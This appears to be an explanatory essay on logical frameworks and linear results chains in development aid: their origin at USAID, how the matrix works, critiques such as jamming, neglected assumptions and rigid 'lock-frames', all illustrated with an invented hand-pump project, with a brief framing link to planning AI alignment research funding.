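# Critiques of logframes and linear results chains in development aid, and what they imply for mapping alignment research

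## What a logframe is and how aid agencies came to depend on it

A logical framework, or logframe, is a table, normally one page long, in which the planners of an aid project set out what the project will do, what they expect to follow from it, how they will measure each step, and what else has to go right. Government aid agencies and charities have used logframes since the 1970s to design projects, choose which to fund, and judge them afterwards. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015), a short guide from a British charity that trains aid workers, describes the logframe as both the best known and the most hotly debated planning tool in international development.

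The reasoning behind the table can also be used outside aid. Money pays for work, the work yields a product, people use the product, and some larger good follows. Funders of AI alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, can reason the same way from a published paper to a safer system. If they do, they will face questions that aid workers have argued over for fifty years.

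### The matrix

The standard matrix has four rows and four columns. Each row holds one level of objective, with the most modest at the bottom. Agencies name the levels differently. The American original had inputs, outputs, purpose and goal, while the European Commission's *Checklist for assessing the quality of the Logframe Matrix* (2025) has activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Activities are the work itself, and inputs are the money, staff and materials the work uses. Outputs are what the project delivers, such as a clinic or a trained nurse. Outcomes are what people do or gain because of the outputs. For example, more mothers come to the clinic. Impact is the lasting change the project is meant to contribute to, such as fewer deaths in childbirth, which many other projects and events also affect.

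In each row, the first column states the objective. The second gives the indicator, which is what someone will measure, and usually a target, which is the amount the project has promised. The third names the source of verification, the record or survey that will supply the figure. The fourth lists assumptions, the conditions outside the project's control that must hold for this row to lead to the one above it.

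The invented logframe below describes a project to install hand pumps in 40 villages, home to about 12,000 people, in a dry district where most families drink from ponds and open wells.

| Level | Objective | Indicator and target | Source of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Young children in the 40 villages fall ill less often | Share of under-fives with diarrhoea in the past two weeks falls from 24% to 16% by the end of year 5 | District health survey | (none) |
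| Outcome | Families drink clean water all year | Share of households that drink only pump water in the dry season rises from 10% to 80% by the end of year 3 | Survey of 600 households | Families keep the water clean at home; no other source of infection gets worse |
| Outputs | Working pumps, and villagers able to repair them | 40 pumps each give 15 litres a minute at handover; 80 villagers pass a repair test; both by month 24 | Engineer's handover certificates; test records | The water table stays within 45 metres of the surface in the dry season; shops in the district town stock spare parts |
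| Activities and inputs | Drill 40 boreholes and fit the pumps; hold 8 repair courses for 10 people each | $400,000 in all: $320,000 for drilling and pumps, $20,000 for courses, $60,000 for staff and surveys | Project accounts; drilling logs | The drilling rig clears customs by month 3; each village agrees on a site |

The top right cell is empty because there is no level above impact for it to lead to. In *Logical Frameworks*, a history and critique of the method, Gasper (2000) noted that some agencies' versions use the cell for conditions that would sustain the benefit in the long run.

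### Vertical and horizontal logic

The table, read from the bottom up, is a series of if-then claims, which planners call its vertical logic. If the contractor drills the 40 boreholes and runs the eight courses, and if the rig clears customs and the villages agree on sites, then the district will have 40 working pumps and 80 people able to repair them. If it has those, and if the water table does not fall and the shops stock parts, then four families in five will drink pump water through the dry season. If they do, and if they keep the water clean at home, then fewer children will fall ill.

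The consultants at Practical Concepts Incorporated who devised the matrix set a strict standard for these claims. Their manual for project managers, *The Logical Framework* (1979), requires the entries at each level, together with the assumptions beside them, to be sufficient to bring about the level above. The firm's seminar notes, *Project Design & Evaluation Concepts*, add that they must also be necessary. The manual relaxes the sufficiency rule only at the top, since one project can contribute to a goal without being enough to reach it.

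Planners were supposed to test their assumptions and change the project if one failed. In the manual's example, the planners of a project for small rice farmers have written "rainfall supply adequate", which no manager can check. They replace it with a figure, ten inches between May and October, and compare that with the weather records. If the records show that less than eight inches fell in June and July in eight of the past 20 years, the assumption fails, and the planners have to add irrigation, find another project to supply it, lower the target or drop the project. Likewise, the planners of the hand-pump project would want to know how far the water table sank in past droughts before they relied on 45 metres.

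Horizontal logic runs across the row and concerns how anyone would know whether the project had reached a given level. The manual compares an indicator to a thermometer, which shows that water is hot without heating it; an indicator likewise shows a result but doesn't cause it. According to the manual, a good indicator specifies quantity, quality and time. For example, "Small farmers increase rice yields" becomes a target for 30,000 farmers with small plots to increase their yields by 50 per cent between October 1979 and October 1981, with rice of the same quality as in the 1979 harvest.

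Each level also needs its own evidence. Planners often offered a finished school building as proof of better education, and Practical Concepts Incorporated counted this among the most common weaknesses in logframes. In the hand-pump table, the engineer's 40 certificates show that 40 pumps exist but not that anybody drinks from them, so the outcome row has a household survey.

In the seminar notes, Practical Concepts Incorporated told trainees that objective verification does not require a number, and that they should choose an indicator before its data source so that they would measure what mattered rather than what was easy. Later practice largely overrode this caution, and by 2000 Gasper could describe logframes as central to a style of management that calls for precisely ordered and generally quantified objectives.

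### Results chains and theories of change

The terms "results chain" and "logframe" can be confused. A results chain is a single line of expected steps from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to impact. In the hand-pump table, it is the column of objectives read from bottom to top. A logframe adds indicators, data sources and assumptions to that chain.

A theory of change is an account, often a diagram with text, of how and why an activity should lead to a change, with its assumptions stated. It can include explanations, branches and loops, which have no obvious cell in the logframe matrix. For the hand pumps, it would have to explain why a family that has always used the nearby pond would walk further to a pump and pay a fee for it. It might show a second route to a different benefit, in which a shorter wait for water leaves girls free to go to school in the morning. It might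 also show a loop in which fees buy spare parts, the parts keep the pump running, and a running pump keeps people willing to pay.

Official usage blurs the distinction. The European Union's grant template, *Logical framework and Activity matrix (annex E3d)* (2021), calls the links between the levels of the logframe the "intervention logic (theory of change)". Whether projects planned with a theory of change have gone better is a separate, empirical question.

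### Origin and spread

In 1969 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) commissioned a study of how it evaluated projects. Leon Rosenberg and colleagues carried it out, first at Fry Associates and then at Practical Concepts Incorporated, and had the four-by-four matrix ready by 1970. According to the Practical Concepts Incorporated manual, they found three problems. Plans were vague, with several objectives per project and no clear link to the activities, so evaluators had nothing to compare the results with. Managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control, and they ended up taking responsibility for no results at all. Without agreed targets, evaluators relied on their own ideas of good and bad, and their reports caused arguments.

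*The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), a review for the Swedish aid agency Sida, traces the method to a US military planning approach that NASA then adapted. The manual makes a more modest claim, that its concepts drew on experience of managing early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine programme. This suggests that the method borrowed ideas from those programmes rather than a ready-made form.

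USAID tried the matrix in 1970 and had used it in 30 country programmes by the end of 1971. Canada's aid agency tested it in 1974 and decided in 1975 to apply it worldwide. The next large change came around 1980, when GTZ, the German government's technical cooperation agency, ordered new studies, some of them again from Practical Concepts, and developed ZOPP, a German acronym for objectives-oriented project planning.

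In ZOPP, participants hold a workshop before filling in the matrix. With an outside moderator, they identify the groups with a stake in the matter, draw the problem as a tree of causes and effects, turn each problem into an objective, and choose one branch to act on. A group planning the hand pumps might put sick children at the top of its tree, with dirty water, missing latrines and distant clinics underneath. It would choose the water branch, and sanitation would appear in the matrix only as an assumption, if at all. ZOPP had mixed results in practice, and GTZ itself downgraded the method in the mid-1990s, but the Norwegian and Danish agencies and the European Community had adopted versions by the early 1990s.

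Gasper traced the rest of the logframe's spread. Britain's aid ministry adopted the basic American matrix in 1986. Sweden's agency, which preferred exploratory programmes without numerical targets, did not adopt logframes until 1993, and the World Bank did not until the mid-1990s. USAID itself lost interest in them in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, before reviving them under new names. By 2000 nearly all aid funding agencies used logframes and most made them obligatory, so thousands of organisations that depended on their grants used them too.

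### The case for the logframe

Practical Concepts Incorporated presented the matrix as a protection for managers. With targets and assumptions agreed in advance, an evaluation could focus on the most realistic plan for the rest of the project instead of "who is to blame?" Managers could report without fear that an assumption had failed, because their superiors had approved it.

The fullest early argument from the user's side came from Basil Cracknell and a colleague named Rednall, who advised the British aid ministry in 1986 on whether to adopt the method. As Gasper summarised their case, they valued the overview first of all. Project documents scattered objectives over many pages, and a one-page synthesis helped busy senior officials and anyone new to the project. They also thought the matrix would be practical to administer. They argued that principles of analysis have little lasting effect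 in a large organisation unless they become part of a compulsory routine, and that cost-benefit analysis had caught on partly because it came with fairly clear instructions, which a matrix with labelled cells also provided. Finally, they acknowledged that objectives are hard to measure in some projects, but argued that existing practice left so much room for improvement that a matrix was bound to help.

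This case is modest and mostly concerns the needs of head offices. "Better than nothing" compares the logframe with the poor project papers of the day, not with other planning methods. Cracknell and Rednall consulted widely among agencies in Europe and North America but did not consult aid recipients. They also said the method would help only if trained people used it thoughtfully and from the start of a project's design.

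Nearly twenty years later, Bakewell and Garbutt heard much the same defence. They circulated a questionnaire widely and put it online, and 18 organisations answered. The common view was that the logframe had many weaknesses but was better than the alternatives. Opinion seemed to depend on a person's role: managers with many projects to follow liked a simplified summary, while people closer to the field were less convinced. One organisation that helped local charities prepare logframes reported that the charities never did so voluntarily. Other organisations had come to find the method useful for their own work, especially where they made grants themselves.

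### Principals and agents

Head offices want such a summary because the people who pay for aid are far from the people who receive it. In economists' terms, a principal wants something done and an agent does it, usually knowing more about the work than the principal. In the hand-pump project, the taxpayers are the principal and the aid agency is their agent. The agency is in turn the principal of the drilling contractor, and the contractor is the principal of the two trained villagers it relies on to look after each pump.

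At every link in the aid chain, the person paying knows less than the person doing the work. The contractor's foreman knows which boreholes he drilled in the wet season, when the water table was high, and which of those may later run dry. The agency's officer in the capital has a certificate for a flow of 15 litres a minute. Taxpayers have, at most, a line in an annual report. The families who use the pump know best whether it works, but they don't pay the contractor or vote for the government that does, so funders learn what they know only if someone asks.

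Practical Concepts Incorporated designed the matrix with this chain in mind and explained the parallel with contract law in an appendix. The upper levels record the "meeting of the minds", the reason both parties signed. Outputs are the deliverables. Assumptions work like *force majeure*, the clause that excuses a party when events outside its control intervene. If the contractor counted on ten vehicles from the host government and only five arrive, the sponsor should expect fewer or worse outputs.

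The manual holds the manager responsible for outputs but not for the outcome. It calls everything from the outputs down the manager's "manageable interest", which he must deliver or explain why he can't. He must also do whatever a reasonable person would do to bring about the outcome, and warn his superiors when it is not coming, but he does not answer for the result. So the contractor answers for 40 pumps, while the agency and the host government answer for whether families drink from them and whether their children are healthier. This is fair to the contractor if there is a drought, but it also means that the agency can hold the contractor to account most firmly for the pumps, which are two steps below what the taxpayer wanted.

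### Donor rules in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission still formally requires logframes, and Britain requires either a logframe or something close to it. The *Programme Operating Framework* (2026) of the FCDO, the foreign ministry that now runs British aid, requires regular reviews of every programme, normally once a year and again after completion, using "an agreed results framework or logframe". Officials must keep that document up to date and have a theory of change that recognises uncertainty and untested assumptions. Small projects get lighter forms, and programmes shorter than 19 months can be exempt from the annual review. A separate rule requires teams to maintain a map of the full chain of principals and agents, covering every organisation through which the money passes from the ministry to the final beneficiaries.

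The European Union allows less choice. The European Commission's users' guide to its grants for work abroad lists the logframe among the annexes that form an integral part of the contract. The Commission's 2025 checklist requires at least one output, one outcome and one impact, an indicator for every result, and a dated baseline and target for every indicator. The matrix has grown to eight columns and the activities have moved to a separate table, but the Commission still has planners test each step with the formula "if, and, then".

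Smaller funders and charity networks also still use logframes. The *Logical Framework for the Action* (2024), a template from the Belgian development agency Enabel, has headings close to those of 1970, plus a separate column for targets. The ACT Alliance's *Guidance Note Results Framework* (2025), written for a network of church-based aid organisations, includes a complete logframe in the plan for a humanitarian project.

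## The causal claim inside a linear chain

The vertical logic of a logframe rests on the claim that the objectives at one level, together with the assumptions listed beside them, are sufficient to bring about the objectives at the next. The planners of the hand-pump project, for instance, claim that their outputs and the listed assumptions are enough to get four households in five to drink pump water through the dry season.

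That is a demanding claim, but it leaves open whether something else would have worked just as well. A condition is necessary for a result only if the result cannot happen without it. Rain is sufficient to wet a street but not necessary, because a burst pipe can also wet it.

### From "enough" to "the only way"

In its manual, Practical Concepts Incorporated tells planners to define "all the necessary and sufficient conditions" for the next objective, but a page later it tells them to define only the sufficient ones. The firm had a sensible reason to include necessity. It wanted planners who had worked down the matrix to work back up it and check whether the purpose needed each output, which would expose unnecessary ones. The repair courses pass this test if the pumps would soon break down for good without them.

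But a part can be necessary to a plan even if the goal could be reached without that plan. Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues (2020), in *Making predictions of programme success more reliable*, draw on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called such a part an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The repair courses are insufficient because trained villagers are no use without pumps. The courses are a necessary part of this plan, which may be sufficient but is unnecessary, because families could also get clean water from a piped supply or by adding chlorine at home.

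Gasper thought that planners who called something necessary were often wrong, either because there was another route to the outcome or because an outside factor was only helpful. The first mistake affects what managers look at. Suppose the contractor has installed only 25 of the 40 pumps by month 24. A manager who believes the pumps are necessary will write off the outcome in the other 15 villages and see no reason to survey them, even though families there may have begun to buy chlorine tablets. Gasper credits this point to Coleman, whose 1993 article on the health impact of water and sanitation projects is subtitled "it ain't necessarily necessary".

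The second mistake makes plans larger. Planners who treat every helpful influence as a prerequisite will want to add hygiene classes, better roads to the villages and a new district water law before anyone drills a borehole.

### Jamming, and links that hold by wording alone

Sufficiency is harder to defend when the levels are far apart. USAID staff called squeezing too many steps into the matrix's four levels "jamming", and it happened most often when planners tried to connect everyday activities to a grand national aim. In the hand-pump matrix, one arrow leads from working pumps to families who drink clean water all year. For that to happen, a family has to trust the new water, walk to the pump, pay the fee, find the pump working and keep coming when the rains refill the pond nearby.

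Some official definitions encouraged jamming. Hellmut Eggers, the architect of the European Union's version of the method, wrote in 1994 that a project's purpose must coincide with a lasting improvement in people's quality of life. Gasper doubted that a project could generally get from its inputs to such an improvement in three steps. He preferred GTZ's 1997 revision, which separated the service on offer, people's use of it, the benefit to them, and the wider goal for the sector.

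Adding rows to the matrix is a simple remedy for jamming. USAID's *The Logical Framework: Modifications Based on Experience* (1973) offered additional rows for intermediate objectives, and INTRAC notes that some agencies still add a level between outputs and purpose. Gasper therefore considered jamming solvable, provided that agencies treat the four-row matrix as a first model to adapt.

In other matrices the levels are too close together. Gasper found planners whose stated purpose was an umbrella term for the outputs, often one containing the word "system". If the outputs are pumps and repairers and the purpose is "a village water system", the project achieves its purpose as soon as it delivers its outputs, because the two entries describe the same thing.

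Words of praise can have the same effect. Gasper criticised an example that the Swedish agency Sida issued in 1998 as a model of good evaluation. The example described its objectives as "better", "improved" or "effective" where it could have said "changed", and so took for granted that the changes would do good. A hand-pump planner would make the same mistake by writing "effective water supply" as the output and "improved access to water" as the outcome. A supply that nobody can reach is not effective, so the link cannot fail. The planner can check for this by trying to imagine the lower objective achieved and the upper one missed. The original wording passes this check and makes a real prediction, because forty pumps could be certified in villages where everyone still drinks from the pond.

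### One purpose, no loops and no clock

Most agencies have allowed a project only one purpose. MacArthur, a planning specialist, explained in 1994 that a good design makes clear from the outset which objective governs the rest. The rule does stop planners from listing everything they hope for, but many projects have two aims that conflict. The hand-pump agency might want clean water within three years and also a district water office that can run the pumps after the agency leaves. Its own engineers could repair a pump in a day, while trainees might take three weeks. If clean water is the only purpose, the training looks like a slow and expensive way to repair pumps, and a manager who wants a tidy design will cut it. The editor of MandE, a website about monitoring and evaluation, met colleagues who insisted on the rule but gave no better reason than that more than one purpose was "not allowed".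 The editor thought they were "pushing a very linear model of reality".

A single purpose also hides connections between causes. Gasper observed that nearly every problem tree is a web, because causes cross from one branch to another and effects feed back on their causes. At the hand pumps, fees fund repairs and a running pump keeps families paying, so neither belongs on a lower level than the other, but the planner has to put one of them there. If a pump stays broken for two months, families go back to the pond and stop paying, which leaves no money for the repair. A short delay can then become a permanent failure, which nobody would expect from reading up a column of objectives.

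Planners have found ways around the single-purpose rule. INTRAC's *Programmatic results frameworks* (2024) suggests drawing the tree or pathway first, so that the links between particular outputs and outcomes stay visible, and then sorting the entries into rows. It also suggests using several logframes for one programme. Practical Concepts Incorporated had already described a nested version, in which one output of a programme manager's logframe becomes the purpose of a project manager's. These arrangements allow branches and more than one purpose. Loops are still a problem, because every arrow in a nested set also points upwards.

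The matrix has no explicit time dimension either. Its targets have dates, but these set when someone will measure a result, not how long the cause takes to work. If families need several dry seasons to change where they draw water, a survey at the end of year 3 might find 40% of households using the pumps, and that figure would not show whether the project had failed or was only slow. Gasper added that planners who lose track of time also lose track of cause. They fill the upper rows with vaguer descriptions of the lower rows instead of later effects, which again produces links that are true by wording alone.

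### The column that planners reach last

Planners could catch many of these faults by giving the assumptions column enough attention. A 1994 handbook told them to fill it in second, but Gasper reported that most worked from left to right and were tired by the time they reached it, after a long struggle with indicators. Some wrote "proper implementation". Others restated the project's own hypothesis, such as that the inputs would lead to the outputs, or left the cell blank. The University of Warwick's *Logical Framework (Logframe)*, a reading guide for researchers, also cites a 2012 review by Vogel that found people using the column for blanket disclaimers.

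Practical Concepts Incorporated had shown how to write a better assumption. In one of its examples, a planner starts with "equipment available on time". The planner is asked what could make this false and thinks of a dock strike. When asked what could cause a strike, the planner learns that the government and the dockers' union are due to sign a contract two weeks before the equipment arrives. The planner then changes the assumption to "Government and dock workers' union sign labor contract by June 28, 1982", which a manager can check in the newspapers.

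Gasper attributed the neglect of the assumptions column more to the pressures on staff than to the layout. Staff who design a project are often in a hurry to commit the money, and a serious doubt about an assumption at appraisal threatens the timetable. By the time of a review, many people have an interest in the project's survival. Gasper also noted that the column originated among American engineers and managers of the late 1960s, who could expect mostly favourable conditions and needed to list only a few exceptions. In a country with a shrinking economy and unpaid officials, an honest list could be longer than the rest of the matrix.

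Gasper (1999) named the resulting failures in *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"*. A logic-less frame has an entry in every cell but no real logic between the levels, typically because someone made the matrix after the project had been designed. A lack-frame leaves out vital parts of the project that do not fit the format, such as a second purpose, an alternative route or a harmful effect. A lock-frame is a matrix that people freeze once it is approved. The first two faults can occur separately. For example, the hand-pump table might be consistent and still leave out the district water office.

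The evidence that logic-less frames were common comes mostly from insiders. An official of the British aid ministry wrote in 1994 that staff there filled in the boxes "usually at the last minute, to secure funding", and Gasper reports similar findings from USAID's reviews in the 1980s. These accounts are credible because the insiders were criticising their own agencies, but they contain no count of how many frames were faulty or how many projects failed as a result.

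### Six links at 90% each

Even a consistent matrix with sound assumptions can mislead people about the odds. Suppose the hand-pump project really depends on six links: the contractor drills good boreholes, the water table holds, the repairers get parts, families switch to the pumps, they keep the water clean at home, and no other source of infection gets worse. Suppose also that each link has a 90% chance of holding, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times:

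0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

A project with six links that are each 90% likely to hold has little better than an even chance of complete success. Jamming those links into the matrix's four levels hides this, because the matrix shows only three arrows between them. A planner who gives each arrow a 90% chance will calculate a 73% chance of success.

Solem's 1987 review of USAID's experience with the method gave the same warning. Gasper quotes it as finding that the "vast majority" of designs that seemed to have dealt adequately with their linkages had "come up short", since a single failed link is enough. Solem wanted the agency to keep reviewing its assumptions and adjust its plans to match, which the review called logical but not common practice. The Practical Concepts Incorporated manual likewise warns that, although there is no set formula for combining the probabilities of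 assumptions, several assumptions that are each somewhat less than highly probable are together a danger signal.

The 53% depends on the links being independent, which they rarely are in practice. If four districts in five have a competent local government, each link there might hold 98% of the time, compared with 58% in the fifth district. The average for each link is still 90%, but the average chance that all six hold rises to about 72%. That chance is 89% in the well-run districts and 4% in the badly run one. The shared cause, local government, therefore raises the average chance of success but concentrates the failures in one district, where a funder with ten projects could lose nearly all of them. At the extremes, six links at 90% give a 90% chance of success if they always fail together and only 40% if no two ever fail at once.

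Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If a travelling mechanic could supply parts 70% of the time when the shops had none, the third link would rise from 90% to 97% and the whole chain from 53% to 57%. A complete second route to clean water, such as chlorine at home, would help far more. If it also had six links at 90%, independent of the first six, the chance that at least one route worked would be 78%. The gain would be smaller if the same weak district office ran both. Solem's warning that one failed link is enough to make a project fail therefore holds only when the project has a single route to its goal.

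The calculation is also limited because it treats each link as either holding or failing outright. If 34 of the 40 pumps work, the project has missed its target, but most of the villages still have water. The multiplication is best used to compare designs and find the weakest link, not to forecast how much good a project will do.

### Effects that have no row

A project can also produce results that nobody intended, and a logframe gives its users no way to find them. Gasper's 1999 paper criticised the method for its focus on "intended effects by intended routes". Each row has an indicator for an objective set in advance. An effect that nobody foresaw has no row, so there is no indicator or survey to detect it.

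Suppose the deep groundwater in the hand-pump district contains arsenic, which harms people over many years. The share of households that drink pump water rises to 80% and diarrhoea among young children falls to 16%, both as planned. Every indicator in the matrix meets its target while the water is poisoning 12,000 people. Better data on the same indicators would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to test the water for a reason outside the plan, or ask villagers an open question about what has changed.

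The same narrow focus can lead evaluators to credit the project for other people's work. If a vaccine reaches the district in year 2, diarrhoea may fall to 16% whether or not anyone uses the pumps. Surveys before and after the project measure the total change, and only a comparison with similar villages without pumps can separate out the project's share. Gasper identified a harder case, in which an outside factor changes how well the project works. For example, pumps may prevent more illness in villages that also have latrines. The pumps' share of the improvement is then not fixed, and a result from one district may not hold in another.

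Practical Concepts Incorporated foresaw part of this. In an appendix, the firm told evaluators of a successful project to look for unplanned factors that had helped it succeed, because the project's hypothesis was only "a limited view of the world". That instruction covers unexpected causes of the planned result, but not unexpected consequences. Two remedies for this add something from outside the matrix. According to Gasper, some later manuals added questions about negative effects to their checklists. Bakewell and Garbutt describe a charity that was encouraging its regional staff to note signs of impact in diaries and visit reports, so that surprises might be noticed.

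### What defenders reply

The simplest defence is that a summary has to leave things out. In its 1973 guidance USAID compared the logical framework concept to a game of chess and the matrix to the board. It expected a separate project paper to spell out the details, and other documents to cover activities and schedules. MacArthur likewise objected that critics were looking for qualities the matrix was never meant to have. This defence works where people read the longer document, or where earlier research has already established the link. Gasper gave the example of iodine supplements. If trials in one district short of iodine show that supplements prevent cretinism and child deaths, a programme in another such district may need only to check that people receive them. The defence fails when a funder makes the matrix part of a contract and judges the project by it, as the European Commission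 does, because the omissions then affect what people do.

Defenders also say that the format exposes careless thinking. Users told Bakewell and Garbutt that it stopped "waffle" and "woolly thinking", and Gasper agreed that an empty assumptions cell at least makes the neglect visible. One practitioner wrote on an Oxfam blog that the "program logic" diagrams donors now seem to prefer are a step backwards, because they do not explain their higher-level outcomes. But a blank cell is useful only if a reviewer notices it and can send the plan back. USAID offered planners an optional extra column for verifying assumptions in 1973, and Gasper was still recommending the same column in 2000.

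The best evidence for this defence concerns people who did have that power. In the 1990s, the logframe's assumptions column gave social planners at the British aid ministry an official place to ask how a community would respond to a project. Engineers and economists had previously been able to brush such questions aside. Gasper, a critic of the method, reports this as a real gain. He also concluded that giving a motivated group the responsibility and access to check assumptions does more good than changing the logframe's layout. On that reading, the logframe helped because the ministry employed people whose job was to ask such questions.

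Another reply, from Solem, is that the tool is good but its users misapply it, so agencies should train them better. Gasper answered in the logframe's own terms that an agency introducing the method is running a project, and that one of the project's assumptions is that ordinary users will have the time, skill and motivation to use the method well. If that assumption is false, more training manuals will not make the project succeed.

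Cartwright, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and her colleagues think planners need more causal detail. Their paper, written for a research centre funded by British aid, proposes a "causal-process-tracing theory of change", which sets out every step from the programme to its result. For each step, planners state the general principle by which one thing should cause the next, what has to be in place for it to work, what could derail it, and what could guard against that. They first write a version for all the settings in which the programme might work, then add the details of one particular place.

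For the hand pumps, the principle behind one step might be that families change their water source when the new one takes less time and trouble. The step needs an affordable fee, and a full pond nearby could derail it. In a district where farmers have cash only after the harvest, "affordable" may mean a single payment in that month. The authors argue that such details decide whether programmes work. They cite schemes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that did not exist. A planner who had written "the family walks to the clinic" as a separate step would have had a reason to check that there was one.

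Each added step brings another probability to multiply, so a detailed account may make a project look less likely to succeed than a short one. This is an advantage, because the risks were there all along and planners can now do something about them. The case for better prediction rests on argument and three worked examples, about mobile phones for child nutrition, anti-corruption work and cash payments for school enrolment, not on a trial that compared forecasts made with and without the method. The authors admit that a good account is hard to construct and may require new research. They also limit their question to whether a programme will achieve "a set of specified results", so even a very thorough planner could follow their advice and fail to check for harms outside those results, such as arsenic in the water.

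## When an approved plan cannot be changed

Suppose somebody does test the water, and in month 14 of the hand-pump project, with 20 of the 40 pumps in place, a laboratory finds arsenic in the water from eight of them. The manager should close those eight, test each new site before installing a pump, and spend some of the remaining money on another source of clean water. But the logframe's target is still 40 pumps by month 24. If the manager can get the target changed within a few weeks, the project loses some time and money, but if nobody can change it, the contractor may well go on drilling.

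If the logframe matrix cannot be changed once it is approved, it has become a lock-frame. It then serves what Gasper called "one-way accountability", in which the recipient of the money answers to the funder but not the reverse.

A commitment becomes a lock-frame when it still binds people after the reason for it has gone. The original plan may have been reasonable, as the hand-pump design was given what its planners knew. Even a foolish plan does little damage if people can drop it in month 2. Not every binding promise is a lock-frame. If the contractor would rather drill 25 easy boreholes than 40, the agency should hold him to 40, because the villages still need the water.

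Box-filling, which produces logic-less frames, is a separate fault from failing to revise the plan. Gasper found both in USAID's reviews, where staff filled in the boxes and then never updated them. But a carefully reasoned matrix can also go unrevised, perhaps more easily, because staff have put more work into it.

A matrix can also go out of date without constraining anyone. In many of the organisations that Bakewell and Garbutt consulted, staff used the logframe to plan the project and then put it aside until headquarters or the donor asked to see it. If the hand-pump staff stopped drilling in month 14 and told nobody, the outdated matrix would not constrain them, at least until an evaluator arrived with the original table. A count of unrevised logframes would therefore overstate how many projects could not change course.

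### How a plan freezes

The logframe's designers wanted projects to adapt. USAID's *The Logical Framework A Managers Guide*, the 1979 manual by Practical Concepts Incorporated, expects a reasonable contractor to "modify or add to the list of outputs as necessary to realize purpose". A driller who kept drilling into poisoned groundwater because his contract specified 40 boreholes would not be meeting that expectation.

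When a funder attaches the logframe matrix to the grant agreement, as the European Commission does, every change to the plan is also a change to the contract. Bakewell and Garbutt found that people often treated the logframe as a contract even though they knew it was meant to be a summary.

Revising the plan then requires new approval. According to papers that Gasper reviewed, staff at the German agency GTZ avoided the work of asking higher levels for new approvals and facing new appraisal missions. The hand-pump manager would have to write to the country office, which would write to the capital, while the idle drilling rig ran up daily charges. A visiting appraisal team might also reopen questions about the rest of the project. Continuing to drill would be easier for the staff involved, but worse for the families who drink the water.

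Asking to change a plan can also be embarrassing. The GTZ staff were afraid of appearing to admit an error. Bakewell and Garbutt describe a charity's local partner in Central America that had promised in its logframe to put up a building so that a social business could expand. The business turned out to be losing money, but the partner still felt obliged to build, and only eventually went to the charity to "beg for clearance" to postpone. The charity said its partners had come to feel ashamed of departing from a plan even when circumstances had changed. In this case, shame seems to have held the partner back more than any refusal by the charity.

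Wide consultation is a common remedy for plans imposed from above, but it can make a plan harder to change by giving more people a stake in keeping it. One organisation spent two years preparing the logframe for a water project. Other organisations told Bakewell and Garbutt that a logframe was very hard to reopen after so many hours of negotiation. If all 40 villages had argued over who would get a pump first, a manager who wanted to move money away from eight of them would have to restart the argument.

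Finally, donors often hire outside evaluators to score the project on its original indicators. These evaluators took no part in the planning and may not know why the planners chose a figure. USAID's manual presented this as a convenience, since the evaluator would only have to collect the data and judge the project against its own "pre-set standards of success". By those standards, a manager who stopped at 20 of the 40 planned pumps has delivered only half the output. The manager can foresee this score in month 14, so it affects the decision whether to stop drilling.

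Charities cause some of this rigidity themselves. Bakewell and Garbutt found that they were reluctant to use the freedom some donors offered them, and even more reluctant to pass it on to their own partners. One Swedish charity admitted that Sida's requirements were quite relaxed, but it still insisted on logframes from its partners because it saw no other way to manage its grants.

### What the agencies found

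USAID had used the matrix longest, and its own reviewers recorded the problem in the 1980s. Gasper drew on two of them, Hageboeck (1983) and Solem (1987). The reviews of that decade described matrices that staff never updated and projects that broke promises to collect and use information. Solem interviewed evaluation officers in the agency's bureaus and reported that people often saw logframes as "blueprints" that nobody could change once they were made. Gasper heard similar things from staff and other informants at several agencies in the 1990s. He does not say how many people he or Solem spoke to.

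GTZ went further and changed its rules. Many people there said that ZOPP, its workshop-based version of the method, had produced clearer objectives and involved more people. But their accounts, many of them papers for a 1996 GTZ workshop, also described oversimplified plans that staff treated as bibles and blueprints. GTZ's guidelines from that year acknowledged that people had seen the plan as "a rigid directive". For a long time only headquarters staff had attended the first planning workshop, so some of these rigid plans had been started far from the projects. In 1996 and 1997 GTZ loosened its procedures and relaunched ZOPP as one set of tools among many, to be used flexibly and selectively.

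*Lehren aus 15 Jahren ZOPP* ("Lessons from 15 years of ZOPP"), a German journal article from 1998, adds that GTZ at first kept applying the method quite rigidly even after its weaknesses had become clear. According to the article, the reforms corrected only some of the faults, and the most serious one left was that GTZ committed itself too early to a sector and a partner organisation. If GTZ had chosen "water" and signed an agreement with the district water office before anyone drew up the hand-pump logframe, no later change to the logframe would turn the project towards latrines, even if latrines would prevent more illness.

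The relaunch is better evidence than a complaint in an interview, because GTZ had little reason to downgrade its own method, which other donors had copied, unless it saw serious faults in it. But the relaunch does not show how much harm the rigidity did. GTZ changed several things at once, and in 2000 Gasper thought it too early to judge the new version. Most of what supporters of the new version had written was advice, predictions and model cases.

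In their review for Sida, Bakewell and Garbutt wrote that organisations could in theory revise the logframe during a programme, but that this "rarely happens". Their brief allowed 120 hours for the whole study, and they interviewed only one or two people in each of the 18 organisations, all at headquarters. Anonymity probably helped these people speak freely about a requirement that their funders had imposed. But headquarters staff may not hear about small changes made in the field, or about changes that people wanted but did not dare request. One donor representative claimed to encourage partners to review their logframes, but also thought that a well-designed logframe would not need changing. A partner who sensed this second view would have good reason to distrust the encouragement.

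In *SIDA's LFA Papers*, Greg Armstrong, a consultant who trains aid organisations in results-based management, called the review's findings indicative, given its small sample. But over five years he had seen at least four projects change their indicators, and sometimes their intended results, partway through. Each was worth between $5 million and $10 million, and their fields ranged from parliamentary development to environmental management. His examples show that projects of this size can be revised, but not how often this happens, because he does not say how many other projects he knew. If he knew 50 in total, four revisions would still fit the description "rarely".

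Opinions like these can show that plans do become fixed and how it happens, but not how often. Staff at different agencies described the same obstacles over some 20 years, although their accounts were not entirely independent, since Bakewell and Garbutt had read Gasper and took the word "lockframe" from him. To calculate a rate, a researcher would have to find the projects whose circumstances had changed enough to call for a revision, then count how many were revised in time. The count would leave out projects in stable districts, where an unaltered logframe is not a failure.

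### Whether the fault lies in the tool

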